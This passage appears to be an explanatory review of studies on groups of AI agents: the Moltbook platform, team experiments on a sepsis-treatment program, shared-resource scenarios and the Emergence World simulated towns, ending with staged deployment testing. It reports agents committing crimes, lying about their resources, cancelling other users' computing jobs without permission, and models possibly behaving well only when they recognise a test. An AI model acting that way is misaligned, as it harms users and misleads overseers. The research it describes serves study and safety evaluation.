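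No lasting leaders emerged either. Li and colleagues ranked accounts for each day by how much attention they received from other prominent accounts, and the top accounts kept changing.

An agent can respond to a past exchange only if a later prompt contains some trace of it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, while Li and colleagues list memory as a feature that sets Moltbook apart from earlier agent societies. Owners choose how their agents store memories, and outsiders generally can't see those choices. The lack of influence could therefore come from the models or from missing memory. If memory is the problem, a software update could create leaders and fashions on Moltbook without any change in the models. Researchers could test this by running the same agents with and without memory.

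### Who is behind the accounts

Li and colleagues report about 2.6 million registered agents, but Di Ciocco and colleagues found only 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by the end of July. Some of those accounts are not autonomous agents. Goyal and colleagues cite a study that found that only a minority of active agents were autonomous, but they couldn't analyse these separately because their own data don't show which accounts are autonomous.

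Other accounts may not use a language model to decide what to write. The most active persistent account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. A model could hardly have read a post and written a reply in that time, so a script was probably sending prepared or batched text.

A study of what public platforms for agents will look like should include scripts and accounts directed by people, since other platforms will attract them too. But these accounts could distort conclusions about how autonomous agents treat one another. For example, an owner who uses an account for advertising may have it post in every community and never reply, which would make agents seem less sociable than they are.

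Changes to the instruction file could help researchers partly solve this problem. Accounts that change their behaviour soon after a new version appears are probably following the file automatically, and researchers could check whether the other findings hold among them. This wouldn't separate independent agents from those whose owners have told them exactly what to say.

### Which laboratory expectations held

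Moltbook agents were very responsive to their instructions, as experiments with prompts would suggest. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the platform's instructions. New rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, but agents ignored advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in their checklist. Commenting was part of the routine from the start, which may be why a post could attract thousands of comments and hardly any votes. The daily number of posts halved after the instruction file was redesigned in March, but all the agents received the new version, so other causes may have contributed.

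Attention on Moltbook was also as unequal as in simulated social networks. The top 1% of accounts received 43.5% of all upvotes on posts. But the accounts with the most karma, the site's reputation score, had written very few posts, so this inequality may not have arisen the way it does in the simulations.

Moltbook lacked the relationships and continuing conversations of Smallville, where every agent had a life story, a memory and neighbours it kept meeting. But its agents were more varied than those in most simulations, because they had different owners, prompts and models. Goyal and colleagues found individual agents easier to tell apart by their writing than Reddit users, mainly because some very active agents had unusual styles.

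Ashery and colleagues found that agents can form conventions, but their agents earned points for matching a partner. Moltbook gives agents no comparable reward for agreeing, so its lack of lasting leaders and shared reference points doesn't contradict that finding.

### Teams that leave problems to someone else

Outsiders don't know which models Moltbook's agents use, so they can't tell how much of the agents' behaviour comes from the model. In experiments, researchers can keep the model fixed and change the group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model.

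In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up.

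A single agent wrote the whole program. In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. A second task was to build a news recommender that balanced avoiding misinformation against attracting views. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

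| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |

Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and group about 30 times. Even if the scores, which range from 0 to 1, varied as much as possible, the difference between the average scores of two sets of 30 runs would have a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The three large gaps on the sepsis task exceed this margin, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

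The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do these things less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

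This supports their explanation without proving it. Nobody assigned teams at random to test their programs, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its judgments. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Changes to the teams provide firmer evidence, because the researchers controlled what changed. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Group chats and code reviews didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

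### Agents with different owners

Everyone in those teams worked on the same project. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user and made the users share a scarce resource. They compared these groups with a single coordinator that served all the users. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement.

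In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. A larger share of agents stayed passive in larger groups. In groups of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In groups of 16, those shares fell to 10% and 25%.

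Letting agents message each other directly doesn't always improve their results. In a simulated clinic where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 groups succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The groups without direct messages could still share information through patient notes.

A third setting shows that a group can communicate and still fail because of poor timing. Agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made an unusual request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, this request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's prompt at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67% of completed runs, because agents often paid before the messages sent to them appeared in their prompts.

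Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents then honoured the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran the cases unchanged. Letting only a designated leader pay hardly helped, although leaders had greatly improved the computing groups, so the right remedy depends on why a group fails.

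Some of the coordinator's advantage came from having every request in one prompt. In the clinic, its lead nearly disappeared for three of the five models when each patient gave all the relevant facts in a single call. Better instructions also raised the Opus 5 groups' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the coordinator didn't receive those instructions.

### Five simulated towns

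The differences between models look most dramatic in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by the company Emergence AI. For 15 days, ten agents in each of five simulated towns could talk, trade, vote on laws and earn the energy they needed to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the software made all three possible. Four towns each used one model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Emergence AI's web page about the experiment, also titled *Emergence World*, gives the numbers of crimes.

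| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Angelo's *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), presented this as a ranking of the models. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank them, because each row comes from one run. They ran each version of the town several times and say the general outcome was consistent, but they don't give the number of runs or the other runs' results.

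The number of runs matters more than the number of crimes. The 683 crimes in the Gemini town aren't independent pieces of evidence, since one crime may provoke another. Suppose there were two Claude towns and two Gemini towns, and both Claude towns had fewer crimes than either Gemini town. If the model made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in six. With four towns of each kind, the same result would happen by chance one time in 70. If "several" meant four or more, the unpublished runs could be good evidence that the models behave differently in this town.

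They still wouldn't show that Claude makes societies safer in general. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to do what they needed to survive, which may reflect trouble with the town's 120 or so tools rather than with one another. The ranking also depends on the measure. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the town's records and confirmed more deception in the Claude town than in any other. In 18 cases, its agents lied about their resources, typically by begging for credits while they still had some.

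Emergence AI also reports that peaceful agents can learn bad habits from others, because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own. The paper records three such crimes in 8,168 actions, all committed by one agent. Grok agents changed more, with crimes falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Their neighbours may have caused the drop, but each town was run only once. The total number of crimes in the mixed town is also uncertain, because the reported total is 352 but the paper's counts for each agent add up to 237.

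### What might carry over to future models

A finding is more likely to hold for future models if it comes from the rules and structure of the group. An agent that pays before its messages arrive can't take them into account, however intelligent it is, so future models will fail in the same way unless they learn to wait. By contrast, Paliskara and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. This behavior depends on the model, so it could change with the next version of any of them.

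Shared weights can also create problems that depend on whether agents see the same prompt. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete at most eight jobs. Each prompt included a number. Groups running on OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Groups running on a Gemini model improved from 5.50 to 7.25.

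Both conditions used the same prompts, distributed differently among the groups, and almost the same share of agents chose the option labelled A. The improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. Any population of identical agents given identical information could crowd onto the same option. But the remedy works only if the model responds to the number, and Claude Haiku agents chose A in every condition.

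Testing a result on models from several companies helps to show whether it comes from how the group is organized or from the quirks of a particular model. In Paliskara and colleagues' study, groups did worse than a coordinator in all four settings and with most models, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to one model. The evidence would be stronger if the models had been developed independently, but companies train on much of the same text and often imitate one another's methods.

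Repeating an experiment on successive models is a more direct test. Srinivasan and colleagues did this with models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, all from one company. Someone who saw only the sepsis results might predict that more capable models will be less safe in teams, but the recommender results for Mythos Preview suggest the opposite. Teams still tended to do worse across models, but how much worse followed no trend that could be used to forecast the next model. The effect of model size was also inconsistent in the SILICA games, where larger models were closer to human behaviour in one generation of Qwen and further from it in another.

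More capable models may also recognize social experiments more often, so a new model might behave well in a test because it detects what is being tested. Comparing the model's behavior in the laboratory with its behavior in real use could reveal this, but repeating the laboratory experiment wouldn't.

### Testing a prediction in stages

Staged deployment allows such a comparison without exposing everyone to a failure. Suppose a company wants customers' agents to arrange group meals. Based on laboratory tests, it predicts that a check for unread messages will raise from 40% to 60% the share of orders that meet an unusual request. The company writes down this prediction and the result that would count against it.

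At first, the agents only prepare orders, and people decide whether to place them. This brings in real owners and requests while the agents still can't spend money. Next, the agents place small orders themselves, under a spending limit. Later stages add larger groups and agents from other companies. Because each stage adds only one or two conditions, the company knows where to look when a prediction fails. For example, if the check works until agents can spend money, the company should examine how they behave at payment.

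At every stage, the company turns the check on for a randomly chosen half of the groups. It has to randomize whole groups because one agent that waits for messages changes the order for its whole group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, it needs about 95 groups in each half. For a rise from 40% to 50%, it needs about 385 in each half.

Moltbook could test changes to its instruction file in a similar way by sending each new version to some agents before others. But dividing agents by community wouldn't keep the two groups separate, because so many agents post in several communities.

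Rare harms are harder to test for. If nothing goes badly wrong in 300 independent orders, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable for lunch orders but not for urgent medical appointments. Agents running on the same model can also fail in the same unusual situation, so we can learn little from 300 ordinary orders about what happens when that situation affects thousands of groups on the same day.

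When the company changes models, it should repeat both the laboratory test and an early stage of deployment. After several changes, it can check whether models that did better in the laboratory also did better with customers, and how far off the predictions usually were. It can use these results to decide how widely to deploy the next model at first.
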